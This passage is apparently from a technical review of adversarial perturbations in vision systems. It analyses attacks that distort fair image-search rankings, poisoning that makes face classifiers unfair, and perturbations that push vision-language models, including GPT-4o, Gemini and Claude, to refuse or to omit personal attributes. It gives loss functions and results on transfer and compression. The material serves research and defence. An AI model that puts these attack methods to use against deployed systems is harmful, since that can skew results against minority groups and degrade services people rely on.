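The effect on skew shrank as the list grew, probably because a list of 50 drawn from 75 to 131 candidates has room for many people from each group. Attention did not recover in the same way, since the attack still changed who appeared at the very top. Ghosh and colleagues measured the relevance of the results with NDCG, a weighted average of relevance scores in which higher places count more. It never changed by more than 0.7%, so users would have had little reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

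The source model the generator had trained against and the network that supplied the embeddings made little difference, though embeddings from ResNet-18 were slightly harder to disrupt than the others. FairFace is also a ResNet, so this is the opposite of what Mamede and colleagues found with deepfake detectors, where perturbations transferred best between models with the same backbone.

The attack's effect depended on the query. It worked best on "Tennis Player", where light-skinned people had the largest lead in relevance. It had the least effect on attention for "Person eating pizza", the only query where minority groups had higher relevance scores than the majority.

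The changes in ranking are smaller than these percentages suggest. Each place in the list gets 64% as much attention as the one above it, so a group with a single picture in the list loses 36% of its attention when that picture drops one place. An η of 30% can therefore mean less than one lost place for one person. This is still harmful if it happens on every search, but it is much less severe than removing a group from the results.

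A more serious problem is that η compares light-skinned men only with whichever group did worst. Suppose light-skinned men gain 5%, dark-skinned men gain 40% and dark-skinned women lose 25%. Then η is 30%, even though dark-skinned men gained the most.

Random reshuffling would also produce a positive η, because the lowest of three random changes is usually negative. If the changes for the four groups were independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, η would average about 8.5 points. Ghosh and colleagues don't list random noise of the same strength among their settings, so part of the reported effect may come from disturbing the embeddings in any way, rather than from moving people between groups. More noise would also raise η, so the increase in η as more pictures are perturbed doesn't rule this out.

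### Why relabelling in either direction favours the majority

Oddly, all four aims gave similar results. A generator that made the source model classify dark-skinned men as light-skinned helped light-skinned men about as much as one that did the reverse.

The 12 candidates show how this can happen. Suppose all 8 light-skinned people have higher relevance scores than the 4 dark-skinned ones, and a ranker that counts labels picks a proportional top six:

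| Labels given to the ranker | Top six by label | Top six in reality |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 4 light, 2 dark | 4 light, 2 dark |
| Two dark-skinned people labelled light | 5 light, 1 dark | 5 light, 1 dark |
| The four most relevant light-skinned people labelled dark | 2 light, 4 dark | 6 light, 0 dark |
| Everyone's label swapped | 2 light, 4 dark | 4 light, 2 dark |

In the second row, the dark-skinned group appears to make up only a sixth of the candidates, so it is due one place instead of two. The two relabelled people gain nothing, because they now compete with eight light-skinned people who are all more relevant. In the third row, the "dark" group is due four places, and the four light-skinned people with the wrong label take all of them.

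Ghosh and colleagues explain their result with a similar example, but it doesn't quite fit the re-ranker they attacked. Shopify's formula contains no population shares, so it can't allot a group fewer places because the group is smaller. It produces the same outcome for a different reason. If a perturbation changes the distances of the dark-skinned candidate for second place from 14 and 10 to 10.5 and 13.5, that candidate's value falls from 6.98 to 0.96, and the light-skinned candidate takes the place with 0.99. If the perturbation instead gives the light-skinned candidate distances of 14 and 10, that candidate's value rises to 7.01, which is higher than the dark-skinned candidate's 6.98. In both cases the re-ranker can no longer distinguish between the two candidates, so their relevance determines which one ranks higher.

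Wrong labels can help the minority in a fair ranking, although Ghosh and colleagues say they always harm it, whichever way the errors go. For example, if the 4 dark-skinned people were instead at the top of the relevance order and the two most relevant were labelled light, the ranker would reserve one place for the "dark" group and five for the "light" group. The mislabelled pair would take two of those five, so the top six would contain 3 dark-skinned people, one more than with correct labels.

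Wrong labels weaken the re-ranker's correction, so the list tends to move back towards the order by relevance, which helps whichever group that order already favoured. In the experiment that was usually light-skinned men, and the weaker effect on attention for the pizza query fits this explanation. Ghosh and colleagues also conclude that their attack apparently can't be used to favour a minority group, but η for light-skinned men is a poor test of that, because it can be high even when another group gains more.

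### The ranker that uses labels

The most direct attack fools a demographic classifier whose labels go straight into the ranker. Ghosh and colleagues tried this on LinkedIn's DetConstSort, using labels inferred by DeepFace and FairFace. DetConstSort's results were already unfair before they perturbed any images, and the attack did not worsen skew or attention.

They rightly warn against reading this as robustness. The inferred labels contained so many ordinary mistakes that the ranker's results had little fairness for an attack to reduce. A more accurate classifier might make the results fairer, and they expect the attack would then succeed, since it worked on a re-ranker that uses no labels. This is plausible but untested. The one successful attack reached its target indirectly, by disturbing the embeddings of general-purpose image networks, so nobody has yet shown that a perturbed picture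 can cause a wrong label which then makes the list unfair.

Ordinary classification errors may be a more pressing problem for operators than attacks, because a search engine that relies on inferred skin tone can treat people unfairly even when nobody attacks it.

### How much this shows about skin tone

Neither source model predicts skin tone, and Ghosh and colleagues could not find commercial software that did. They therefore converted race labels to skin tone labels, mapping White, East Asian and Middle Eastern to "light" and Black, South Asian and Hispanic to "dark". They call the mapping crude but defend it as good enough for a successful attack.

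Under this mapping, a generator can count as changing someone's skin tone without affecting anything a person would recognise as skin tone. If a perturbation changes the label from "Hispanic" to "White", the face is counted as having gone from dark to light, even if its colour is the same. FairFace is also especially unreliable on Latino faces. The mapping has no entry for Southeast Asian, one of FairFace's seven groups. Dividing faces into light and dark also discards most of what skin tone scales record. Even a finer scale from light to dark would leave out hue, which Thong and colleagues measure separately as an angle from red to yellow.

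The experiment measured changes in a ranking, not classifier errors. Ghosh and colleagues show one photograph of a light-skinned tennis player whom DeepFace classifies as dark-skinned after the perturbation, but DeepFace was a source model, so the example doesn't show whether the perturbation fools unseen models. Their main results don't include how often an unseen model misclassified skin tone.

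There appears to be no published test of adversarial perturbations on a dedicated skin tone classifier, such as the SkinToneNet of Matias and colleagues. SkinToneNet is a neural network, so it is probably vulnerable in the same way as other networks. The effect on software that calculates skin tone with a formula can be roughly estimated. Darkening every skin pixel by 10 levels lowers the lightness L* of a medium tone from about 66 to 62. With b* at 18, the individual typology angle falls from 42° to 34°. The usual categories run from above 55° for very light skin to below −30° for dark skin, so this change could move someone into a neighbouring category but not across the whole scale. An attacker who changed the three colour channels by different amounts would also shift b*, and could change the angle somewhat more.

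### Follow-up work and defences

No independent replication seems to exist. One obstacle may be that Ghosh and colleagues did not publish their code. To avoid helping attackers, they offered it only to researchers at research universities and at companies whose products might be vulnerable. They did not attack any search engine in use, and at the time they knew of few services besides Shopify and LinkedIn that used fair ranking.

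*Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, by Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026), reports the closest later experiment. It attacks an earlier step, the model that matches pictures to queries, and uses no fair re-ranker or demographic classifier. The attacker has full access to the matching model. For a query that describes one picture, the attacker perturbs a picture of a person with the other skin tone so that it ranks first. The pictures again came from COCO, with the same kind of light and dark labels. With a budget of 4/255 and both groups equally common in the collection, the perturbed picture came first for 99.4% of queries on CLIP, a widely used matching model, and for 81.6% on the newer BLIP-2. Versions of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to reduce racial bias did no better than the original.

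Success fell sharply, to 17.8%, when BLIP-2 scored the matches with a function that the attacker had not optimised against. This result is the most relevant to the 2022 experiment. The attacker there knew far less about the engine, but had a larger budget and only needed to shift some of the results.

Lazzaro and colleagues also found that, with a much smaller perturbation, CLIP's top result was the perturbed picture for roughly 63% of the queries that described a dark-skinned person, compared with 46% of those that described a light-skinned one. This is probably because CLIP was already worse at finding the right picture of a dark-skinned person, so that picture was easier to displace. The perturbed pictures in the searches for dark-skinned people showed light-skinned people, so the gap isn't evidence that dark skin is easier to perturb.

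As a defence, Lazzaro and colleagues compressed every picture as a JPEG before matching. At the strongest of three settings, the attack's success on CLIP fell from 99.4% to 57.8%. The right picture came first for 21.0% of queries, up from almost none but about half the 41.4% that CLIP achieved without an attack. The attack also remained more effective for queries about dark-skinned people. An attacker who expects compression could account for it when computing the perturbation, but they did not test this. They describe defences in this area as largely unexplored. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026), which uses fake user profiles instead of altered pictures, similarly describes attacks on product and film recommendations as little explored.

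Another option is to rank fairly without using the protected attribute. *Fairness in Ranking* (Kliachkin, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding randomness to the ranking. A perturbation can't distort a ranker's estimate of skin tone if the ranker never extracts skin tone from the picture. But the method was designed to address missing labels and competing definitions of fairness, and it appears not to have been tested on perturbed images. Avoiding explicit labels is not enough by itself, because Shopify's re-ranker also works without them and still takes its information about each person from the pixels.

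Ghosh and colleagues recommend getting the labels from the people in the photographs, with their consent, or from human annotators. If the engine stores these labels separately from the pictures, a perturbation can't change them. Collecting labels this way is feasible for a stock photo agency that knows its models, but much harder for an engine that collects pictures of strangers from the web. Attackers can also add their own pictures most easily to that kind of engine.

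## Perturbations that change the fairness of another model's decisions

If most of the smiling faces in a smile detector's training data were women's, the detector may learn to treat a feminine face as weak evidence of a smile. It will then make different mistakes on men and women, and hiding gender from it should make those mistakes more even between the two groups. Ghosh and colleagues used perturbations to make image search less fair, but most of the experiments below use them to make a model fairer.

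Researchers measure this kind of fairness in two main ways. The parity gap is the difference between the share of men and the share of women who get a positive answer, such as "smiling". The equalized odds gap is the difference between the two groups' false positive rates plus the difference between their false negative rates. If 54% of the women and 40% of the men in the test photographs are smiling, a perfect detector has a parity gap of 0.14 and an equalized odds gap of zero, so the equalized odds gap is better at showing whether errors depend on gender.

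### A generator that hides gender

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models*, trained a generator G to perturb each photograph before it reaches a model already in use, and left the model unchanged. They treat the model as a feature extractor g, which turns the photograph into internal features, and a label predictor f, which turns those features into an answer. A separate network, the discriminator D, predicts the person's gender z from the features.

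Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. With x̂ = x + G(x) as the perturbed photograph and J as the cross-entropy, the discriminator minimises

L_D = J(D(g(x̂)), z),

and the generator minimises

L_G = −L_D − α · H(D(g(x̂))) + β · J(f(g(x̂)), y).

The first term falls as the discriminator gets gender wrong. H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the discriminator's prediction. The last term keeps the model's prediction close to the true label y, such as "smiling".

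Wang and colleagues added the entropy term because fooling the discriminator could move women's features to the men's side, and the model would then treat women as men. But they keep α too small to prevent this by itself. For a photograph of a man with α = 0.1, the first two terms add up to −0.76 if the discriminator gives "male" a probability of 0.5, and to −2.34 if it gives 0.1, so a full flip still has the lower loss. Alternating between training the generator and the discriminator probably does more to prevent flipping. Once most faces have flipped, the discriminator learns to reverse its labels for them, and the generator loses what it had gained.

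The budget was 0.05, or about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues mention ethnicity as a possible target but tested only gender. They trained the first six models below themselves, all with ResNet-18, and the last two are commercial services:

| Decision | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, CelebA | 92.6% → 92.5% | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.03 |
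| Attractive, CelebA | 82.4% → 79.7% | 0.50 → 0.27 | 0.57 → 0.06 |
| Blond hair, CelebA | 95.6% → 94.5% | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.53 → 0.10 |
| Smiling, LFW | 90.4% → 89.8% | 0.34 → 0.29 | 0.15 → 0.05 |
| Wavy hair, LFW | 78.7% → 78.0% | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.16 → 0.07 |
| Young, LFW | 83.8% → 81.3% | 0.35 → 0.23 | 0.55 → 0.29 |
| Smiling, Alibaba | 90.2% → 89.9% | 0.18 → 0.15 | 0.10 → 0.04 |
| Smiling, Baidu | 90.5% → 87.6% | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.04 |

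On the team's own models, the perturbations reduced the equalized odds gap by an average of 66% and lowered accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points. This is about as good as retraining. For "Attractive", a model trained to be fair from the start reached 79.6% accuracy and a gap of 0.07. The perturbations also reduced the gap in models that the team had deliberately made unfair, for example from 0.84 to 0.30 in a classifier for "Young".

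The commercial results show that the effect can transfer. Wang and colleagues had no access to the services' models, so they trained the generator on two of their own and uploaded about 20,000 perturbed CelebA photographs. Baidu's overall accuracy fell by 2.9 points, or nearly 600 more wrong answers. That figure doesn't show whether the gap between genders closed because answers improved for the worse-served gender or worsened for the other. Wang and colleagues call this test a side product of a design that assumes access to the deployed model.

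Hiding gender may not be the only thing that helped. The last term in the loss rewards the generator for making the smile easier to detect, so the generator could learn to recognise smiles and strengthen the evidence for them. The accuracy of one of the deliberately unfair smile detectors rose slightly, from 91.5% to 91.9%, when the photographs were perturbed. Wang and colleagues also trained a generator with the last term alone. Heat maps of a few photographs show that this generator led the unfair models to rely on the eyes or hair, while the one trained with the full loss led them to rely on the mouth. This suggests that hiding gender matters, but Wang and colleagues don't compare the fairness gaps of the two versions.

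### Perturbations as training examples

An owner who can retrain a model can use perturbed photographs as training data instead. One way to break a link between gender and smiling is to train on copies of each face with the gender changed. But image generators tend to change other things as well. Shukla's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), gives examples in which StyleGAN2 made faces more feminine but also gave them darker lipstick and exaggerated smiles. Training on these images could strengthen the link between gender and smiling.

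Shukla uses adversarial perturbations instead, which leave the visible face almost unchanged. The smile detector and a gender classifier share one backbone and differ only in their last layer. The method has three steps:

1. Perturb each training photograph so that the gender classifier gets it wrong, using the gradient sign method or projected gradient descent. Do this with several budgets and keep the original too.
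2. Give each copy a difficulty score of 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the smile detector gives to the correct smile label.
3. Sort the copies by difficulty, divide them into small batches, and train the smile detector on them with their original smile labels.

The perturbed images can also be used to test for bias. In Shukla's examples, noise aimed at the gender classifier also changed the smile detector's predictions before this training. Afterwards, the noise still fooled the gender classifier but no longer changed the smile predictions. Shukla reads the first result as a possible sign that the detector linked smiling with gender. But noise that disrupts one classifier often disrupts another with the same backbone. A fair comparison would need equally strong noise aimed at an irrelevant attribute, such as blurriness.

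The training had mixed results. On CelebA, the equalized odds gap between men and women when classifying smiles fell from 0.088 to 0.050, and accuracy rose from 84.3% to 91.9%. The gap barely changed for wavy hair (0.347 to 0.340) and grew for big noses (0.332 to 0.354). Shukla also trained a gender classifier on UTKFace with age as the protected attribute. Its equalized odds gap between younger and older people fell from 0.216 to 0.195, but its parity gap grew from 0.155 to 0.184.

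Much of the improvement on smiling may come from the ten extra passes through the data, not from the perturbations. The original detector was weak compared with the ordinary ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained on CelebA, which was 92.6% accurate with a gap of 0.077. An earlier paper on the method, *Utilizing Adversarial Examples for Bias Mitigation and Accuracy Enhancement* (Shukla, Srikanth and colleagues, 2024), also started from a weak smile detector on LFW, with 71.3% accuracy compared with 90.4% for the ordinary model of Wang and colleagues.

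The size of the perturbation also made little difference. With a budget of only 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, the gap was 0.054 and accuracy was 91.6%. Saving the picture as an ordinary file would erase a change that small. The results vary between training runs. The original detector's gap averaged 0.14 over five runs but was 0.088 in the main comparison, and this difference is larger than the reported improvement.

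### Making a fair classifier unfair

Zeng, Yue and colleagues, in *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition* (2023), used similar perturbations to damage fairness. Their attack poisons the training data and does not alter the photographs that the finished model classifies. The attacker has full access to the classifier and knows how its owner will train it, but cannot access the test photographs.

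Suppose the attacker wants a smile detector to fail on smiling men. They perturb photographs of smiling men until the network's internal features resemble those of another group, such as smiling women. The perturbation δ minimises

distance(perturbed group, reference group) + α · ℓ(x + δ, "smiling"),

within a fixed budget. The second term keeps the network's answer at "smiling", and the labels in the dataset stay correct. One version of the attack measures the distance between whole groups. The other uses a gender classifier to compare individual faces.

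For example, an attacker could start with a training set of 1,000 photographs each of smiling men, unsmiling men, smiling women and unsmiling women. The attacker adds 250 perturbed photographs of smiling men, and 250 clean photographs from each of the other groups so that the dataset still looks balanced to a person, with 1,250 in each group. But if the network's features place the perturbed men among the women, the network effectively trains on 1,000 smiling and 1,250 unsmiling men, and 1,500 smiling and 1,250 unsmiling women, so a masculine face becomes evidence against a smile.

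These are the parity gaps between men and women for ResNet-18, with the version that compares whole groups:

| Decision | No attack | 5% of data poisoned | Twice as many poisons | Twice as many, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, CelebA | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Smiling, CelebA | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Age, CelebA | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Age, FairFace | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

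The attack did the least damage on smiling, probably because a smile is easy to see, which makes gender less useful for predicting it. Doubling the number of poisoned images made the attack weaker in three of the four cases. Either the results vary a good deal between training runs, or adding more poisoned images stops helping.

Zeng and colleagues gave the attacker a considerable advantage. They retrained only the final part of the classifier on the poisoned data, so it relied on the same features that the attacker had used to compute the perturbations. If the owner chose a different backbone, the perturbations would have to transfer to it. The attack would also be easy to notice in some cases, since accuracy on attractiveness fell from 76.1% to 64.8%, although on smiling it fell only from 92.0% to 89.5%. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes a newer poisoning attack, tested on four base models,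 that damages fairness while keeping overall performance. It leaves the attack's effect on other kinds of data to future work.

The defence, robust-fair training, perturbs every training image to make the fairness gap as large as possible. It then trains the classifier on these images, with equal weight for each demographic group. This roughly halved the gaps in the table, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the models remained less fair than before the attack. The defence can also reduce accuracy. For age on FairFace, the accuracy of LightCNN, a smaller network, fell from 72.5% under attack to 66.5% with the defence.

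No published study appears to have tested this attack, or the generator by Wang and colleagues, on a face model or commercial service from 2025 or 2026.

### Whether hiding an attribute removes its influence

Wang and colleagues say that their generator prevents the model from extracting gender at all. As evidence, they plot the features the model extracts from photographs of men and women, which overlap after perturbation. The model bases its answer entirely on these features, so removing gender from them completely would stop gender from influencing the answer.

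But the features can't lose all information about gender if the answers stay accurate and one gender smiles more. In the example, 54% of women and 40% of men smile. With equal numbers of men and women, someone who sees only a perfect detector's answers and guesses "woman" for every smile and "man" otherwise will be right 57% of the time. The features must carry at least that much information about gender, and may carry more, because the generator learned to fool only the discriminator it trained with. A stricter test would be to train a new gender classifier on the perturbed features.

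Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Reprogramming*, explain the effect differently. They argue that the true information about gender is still in the photograph, but false information outweighs it. They train a visible border or square patch to make a hair colour classifier fairer, then add the same one to every photograph. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if the border is a near-certain sign of one gender, the model treats everyone as that gender and its errors no longer depend on the person's real gender.

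Suppose a model gives odds of "male" of 1 to 9 for a woman's face and 9 to 1 for a man's. A border that multiplies those odds by 1,000 raises the probabilities to 99.1% and 99.99%, leaving almost no difference between the two faces. The actual borders and patches were much weaker. When Zhang and colleagues put three of them on a black image, a gender classifier gave "male" a probability of 80% to 92%. If the black image alone would get even odds, the strongest one multiplies the odds by only 11.5. The woman's probability of being male would then be 56% and the man's 99%, so the two faces would still get very different results. However, the border may have affected the hair colour model more strongly than this gender classifier.

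The method also depends on the model never having trained on pictures with the border. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained on such pictures could learn to ignore the border and use the person's real gender again.

Retraining for fairness can also change how a model uses information about a person's group while removing very little of it. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) measured how well an attacker could infer which group a person belonged to, before and after such training. With access only to the model's outputs, the attacker's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 47.5%, close to random guessing. With access to its internal features, it fell only from 83.4% to 82.9%. Shukla likewise acknowledges that fine-tuning on perturbed images does not address biases the model may already have.

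An outsider may be able to extract demographic information from a model built for another purpose. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) searched for a mask that would turn a filter for sexual and violent images into a demographic classifier. The search used only the filter's outputs and took about ten million queries and five hours. With the best mask, the filter's output separated Black from white faces in UTKFace with 86% accuracy, and distinguished gender and two age groups with 64% to 66% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Cerreta and Costa attribute this to biases already in the filter. However, their masks change brightness and colour over whole regions of the picture, so the ethnicity result could partly come from the filter responding to how light or dark the photograph is.

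*SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) neutralises everything in a picture except the part that should determine the answer, rather than hiding one attribute. Wu and Cai tested this on CLIP, which classifies hair colour by comparing a photograph with the descriptions "blond hair" and "dark hair". Their software finds the hair and perturbs the rest of the picture until it fits both descriptions equally well, which requires no gender labels. Accuracy for the group with the worst results rose from 72.8% to 81.6%, while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.1%. The method stops gender cues outside the hair from affecting the answer, but the length and style of the hair can still reveal gender. Most related methods adjust the text instead of the picture, according to the survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025).

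Gender can also influence a decision through the labels. If the people who labelled CelebA judged the attractiveness of men and women by different standards, a model trained on their labels can learn those standards. The equalized odds gap would not reveal this, because it is calculated on the assumption that the labels are correct, and a model that reproduced them perfectly would have a gap of zero.

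## Experiments on vision-language models

A gender classifier must output "male" or "female", but a vision-language model can describe the same portrait as "a person reading in a park" or refuse to state the person's gender when asked. A perturbation can therefore succeed against a vision-language model by making it either leave out an attribute or get it wrong.

Most of the recent experiments try to make the model refuse to estimate a person's attributes, rather than give a false estimate. A refusal is enough for someone who posts a portrait and doesn't want strangers to collect their age or race. It doesn't help a 15-year-old who wants to pass as an adult, because the operator of an age check has no reason to let them through without an estimate. A refusal also alerts whoever is asking, who can then try another model, while a false answer does not.

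### Free text instead of labels

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the photograph into lists of numbers, a small network converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An attacker with full access to the model can backpropagate from the reply to the pixels, so projected gradient descent works much as it does on a classifier.

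The goal of a perturbation is harder to define for a vision-language model than for a classifier. A reply can reveal age through phrases like "in her thirties" or "college-aged", and gender through a single "his". The person asking also chooses the prompt, so a perturbation has to work for questions its maker never saw. The model may also reveal such information when asked only to describe a picture, for example by beginning with "a young Asian woman".

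Researchers score the replies of vision-language models by searching for telltale words or by using another model to judge them. Neither method necessarily checks whether a reply is true.

### Training an image to trigger refusals

The bluntest approach is to make the model refuse every question about the picture. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leave My Images Alone*, call their version ImageProtector. They pick a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that request" and minimise

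−Σₖ log p(tₖ | x + δ, question, t₁ … tₖ₋₁),

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the refusal. If the model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.5, the loss is 6.9. It falls to 0.5 when each probability reaches 0.95.

A language model writes a set of likely questions in advance, and the software averages the loss over them so that the vision-language model also refuses questions worded differently. The loss can also cover several vision-language models at once. Shao and colleagues tested six open models, using questions about CelebA portraits and three sets of more general pictures.

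In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three open models by asking directly about people's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. The method raised LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate from 2.8% to 76.5% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 9.0% to 96.6%. It also roughly halved their accuracy on unrelated questions about other perturbed pictures, from 62.3% to 32.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 63.1% to 31.4% for Qwen2.5-VL. Xing and colleagues count this loss of accuracy as a defect, although a method designed to block all analysis is meant to have that effect.

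### PrivMark: two directions inside the model

PrivMark tries to remove only the personal details. It starts from pairs of replies that differ in nothing else, such as "a person sitting on a park bench" and "a young Asian woman with brown eyes sitting on a park bench". The software runs both replies through the model and records the hidden states H, the values that the network computes at each layer. It then averages the differences over 4,397 such pairs:

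v = average of [H(neutral reply) − H(revealing reply)].

The result is a direction in the model's internal space that leads from revealing descriptions to neutral ones. Another 4,526 pairs, each with a refusal and a direct answer to a personal question, give a second direction, for refusal.

Xing and colleagues found that the directions for neutral descriptions and for refusal were nearly at right angles in all three models they examined. Pushing a model towards neutral descriptions therefore does little to make it refuse, and a perturbation meant to do both needs a separate loss for each.

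Each loss compares the hidden states for the perturbed and the original picture:

L = −cos(H(x + δ) − H(x), v).

The loss is lowest when the perturbation moves the hidden states exactly along v. A shift of 3 units along v and 4 units sideways has a cosine of 3/5, or 0.6. A shift of 6 and 8 units has the same cosine, so the loss alone would not discourage large sideways shifts, which could disturb the other direction. A penalty on the square of the sideways part discourages them, since that square is 16 for the first shift and 64 for the second.

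For descriptions, the loss covers every position from the start of the image to the end of the question, while for refusals it covers only the last position before the reply, where the model predicts the first word. The software runs 100 steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 26/255, which takes 12 to 15 seconds per photograph. That budget is more than three times the 8/255 common in the experiments on classifiers.

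### What PrivMark suppresses

Xing and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 400 photographs of people. They asked for three descriptions of each, plus one direct question about age, gender, race, eye colour or weight, for a total of 1,600 questions. Their suppression rate is

1 − (mentions after the perturbation) / (mentions before),

counted over the photographs whose original description mentioned the attribute. They measured the cost with OK-VQA, a set of questions that have nothing to do with personal attributes, after perturbing its pictures in the same way. The noise column below comes from their transfer test:

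| Model | Suppression, PrivMark | Suppression, random noise of equal budget | Unrelated questions correct, before | After PrivMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.8% | 1.5% | 62.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 69.4% | 44.9% | 63.1% | 50.0% |
| InternVL3 | 85.9% | 7.0% | 60.6% | 45.5% |

PrivMark's perturbation clearly works on LLaVA and InternVL3. On Qwen2.5-VL, noise alone accounts for well over half of the effect. Plain pixelation scored 65.2% on the same model, which still answered 47.4% of the unrelated questions correctly, so PrivMark's advantage there is mostly that the picture looks better.

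All the models lost between a fifth and a quarter of their accuracy on unrelated questions, and their descriptions of the scene changed too. In one example, a man reading on a park bench became "a person", as intended, but a building and a handbag also appeared in the description. A judge model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) gave the descriptions about 3.3 out of 5 for preserving the rest of the scene, where 3 means that significant content was lost or added.

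The suppression rate can also overstate privacy. If a description used "she" or "woman" five times and now uses "she" once, suppression for gender is 80%, but a reader can still tell the gender. The rate doesn't show how many descriptions didn't mention an attribute at all. The judge model, which could also detect indirect mentions, gave somewhat lower suppression rates of 53.3%, 62.4% and 77.6%.

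Xing and colleagues optimised a different perturbation for direct questions. Refusals rose from 2.8% to 72.7% on LLaVA, from 9.0% to 56.7% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.7% to 85.7% on InternVL3. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell less, to 58.1%, 51.9% and 54.4% respectively.

Someone who posts a photograph can't know whether a stranger will ask a model to describe it or ask a direct question about it, so the results for a single perturbation designed to handle both are more relevant. On LLaVA, it suppressed 47.8% of mentions and produced refusals 53.2% of the time, while the model answered 43.6% of unrelated questions correctly. On Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 58.8%, 43.7% and 40.3%. The combined perturbation reduces Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by more than a third, which the headline results don't show.

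### Gender, age and race

Xing and colleagues conclude that gender is the hardest attribute to suppress, because a model that refers to a person at all tends to need a pronoun or a noun like "man". Their results support this only in part:

| | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, mentions suppressed | 59.6% | 41.3% | 63.6% |
| Gender, mentions suppressed | 23.3% | 75.8% | 80.2% |
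| Race, mentions suppressed | 71.9% | 81.7% | 98.4% |
| Age, refusals | 0.1% → 87.8% | 5.2% → 32.4% | 72.7% → 100% |
| Gender, refusals | 0% → 52.1% | 7.5% → 44.3% | 8.4% → 61.0% |
| Race, refusals | 0% → 77.8% | 15.6% → 99.7% | 76.4% → 100% |

In descriptions, gender was by far the hardest attribute on LLaVA, and age was the hardest on the other two models. For direct questions, gender had the lowest refusal rate of all five attributes on LLaVA and InternVL3. Race was the easiest of the three demographic attributes nearly everywhere, perhaps because the newer models had already learned to avoid it. InternVL3 refused 76.4% of questions about race even without a perturbation.

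Two oddities in the numbers call for some caution. The paper describes the overall suppression rate as a pooled count of all mentions, but the three overall rates it reports are within 0.2 points of the plain averages across the five attributes. Gendered words are probably the most common kind of mention, so a pooled rate for LLaVA would be well below 59.8%. A refusal rate of 0.1% is also impossible with one question on each of 83 photographs, unless it averages over more runs than the paper describes.

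PrivMark also makes faces harder to recognise. Xing and colleagues compared a face network's outputs for each original face and its altered version. The average similarity was 0.50, compared with 0.75 for random noise. They take this as evidence that the perturbation acts on features of the person rather than merely blurring the picture, which seems right. The lower similarity also means that PrivMark, unlike PrivacyNet, does not keep faces matchable by software.

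### Unseen models

As in other tests of transfer, the suppression that matters is what remains after subtracting the effect of equal random noise. Xing and colleagues report that comparison in full, which few papers in this area do:

| Unseen model | Random noise | PrivMark, made on LLaVA-1.5 | PrivMark, made on Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 7.0% | 42.9% | 43.6% |
| GLM-4V | 13.5% | 37.7% | 26.3% |
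| Qwen2.5-VL | 44.9% | 56.6% | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.5% | – | 13.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 11.6% | 13.9% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o | 13.2% | 20.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.4% | 24.0% | 35.0% |

(A negative rate means that the model mentioned the attributes slightly more often than before.)

PrivMark beat noise in every comparison, but with LLaVA as the source model, its margins on the commercial models were only 7.1 points for GPT-4o, 6.8 for Gemini and 2.6 for Claude. When Xing and colleagues repeated the whole procedure seven times, the suppression rate on LLaVA itself had a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so the result for Claude could easily be chance. With Qwen2.5-VL as the source, the margins for GPT-4o and Claude were about 13 points, which is more convincing.

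PrivMark's perturbations had only a modest effect on GPT-4o, but they also made it less accurate on unrelated questions. Perturbations made on LLaVA reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.9%, while noise reduced it only to 70.2%. Compared with noise, PrivMark suppressed mentions at a rate 7.1 points higher and left accuracy 7.3 points lower. ImageProtector suppressed more mentions on GPT-4o (29.5%) and lowered accuracy to 51.8%.

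All three commercial models are old by late-2026 standards. Xing and colleagues call these results archival because a company can change or withdraw the model behind a product name. No one appears to have tested PrivMark on a commercial model released in 2026.

Xing and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to the models' different image encoders, which produce different shifts from the same pixels. The models otherwise share much of the same internal geometry, since the directions extracted separately from Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 had a cosine similarity above 0.7 at every layer. If they are right, computing one perturbation against several encoders should help, which they suggest but did not try.

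### Compression, budget and a nearly universal pattern

Platforms usually compress a photograph on upload, and this weakens PrivMark considerably. On LLaVA, with no noise comparison, the results were:

| Processing | Mentions suppressed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 72.7% |
| Shrinking to 90% of the size | 57.1% | 71.2% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 50.5% | 44.8% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 29.4% | 23.7% |

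Compressing the image at quality 50 halves suppression and removes two thirds of the refusals. Xing and colleagues describe that setting as a deliberate attack because it visibly degrades the picture, but quality 90 is an ordinary setting and already removes more than a third of the refusals. They did not include compression in the optimisation, though doing so might make the perturbation more robust.

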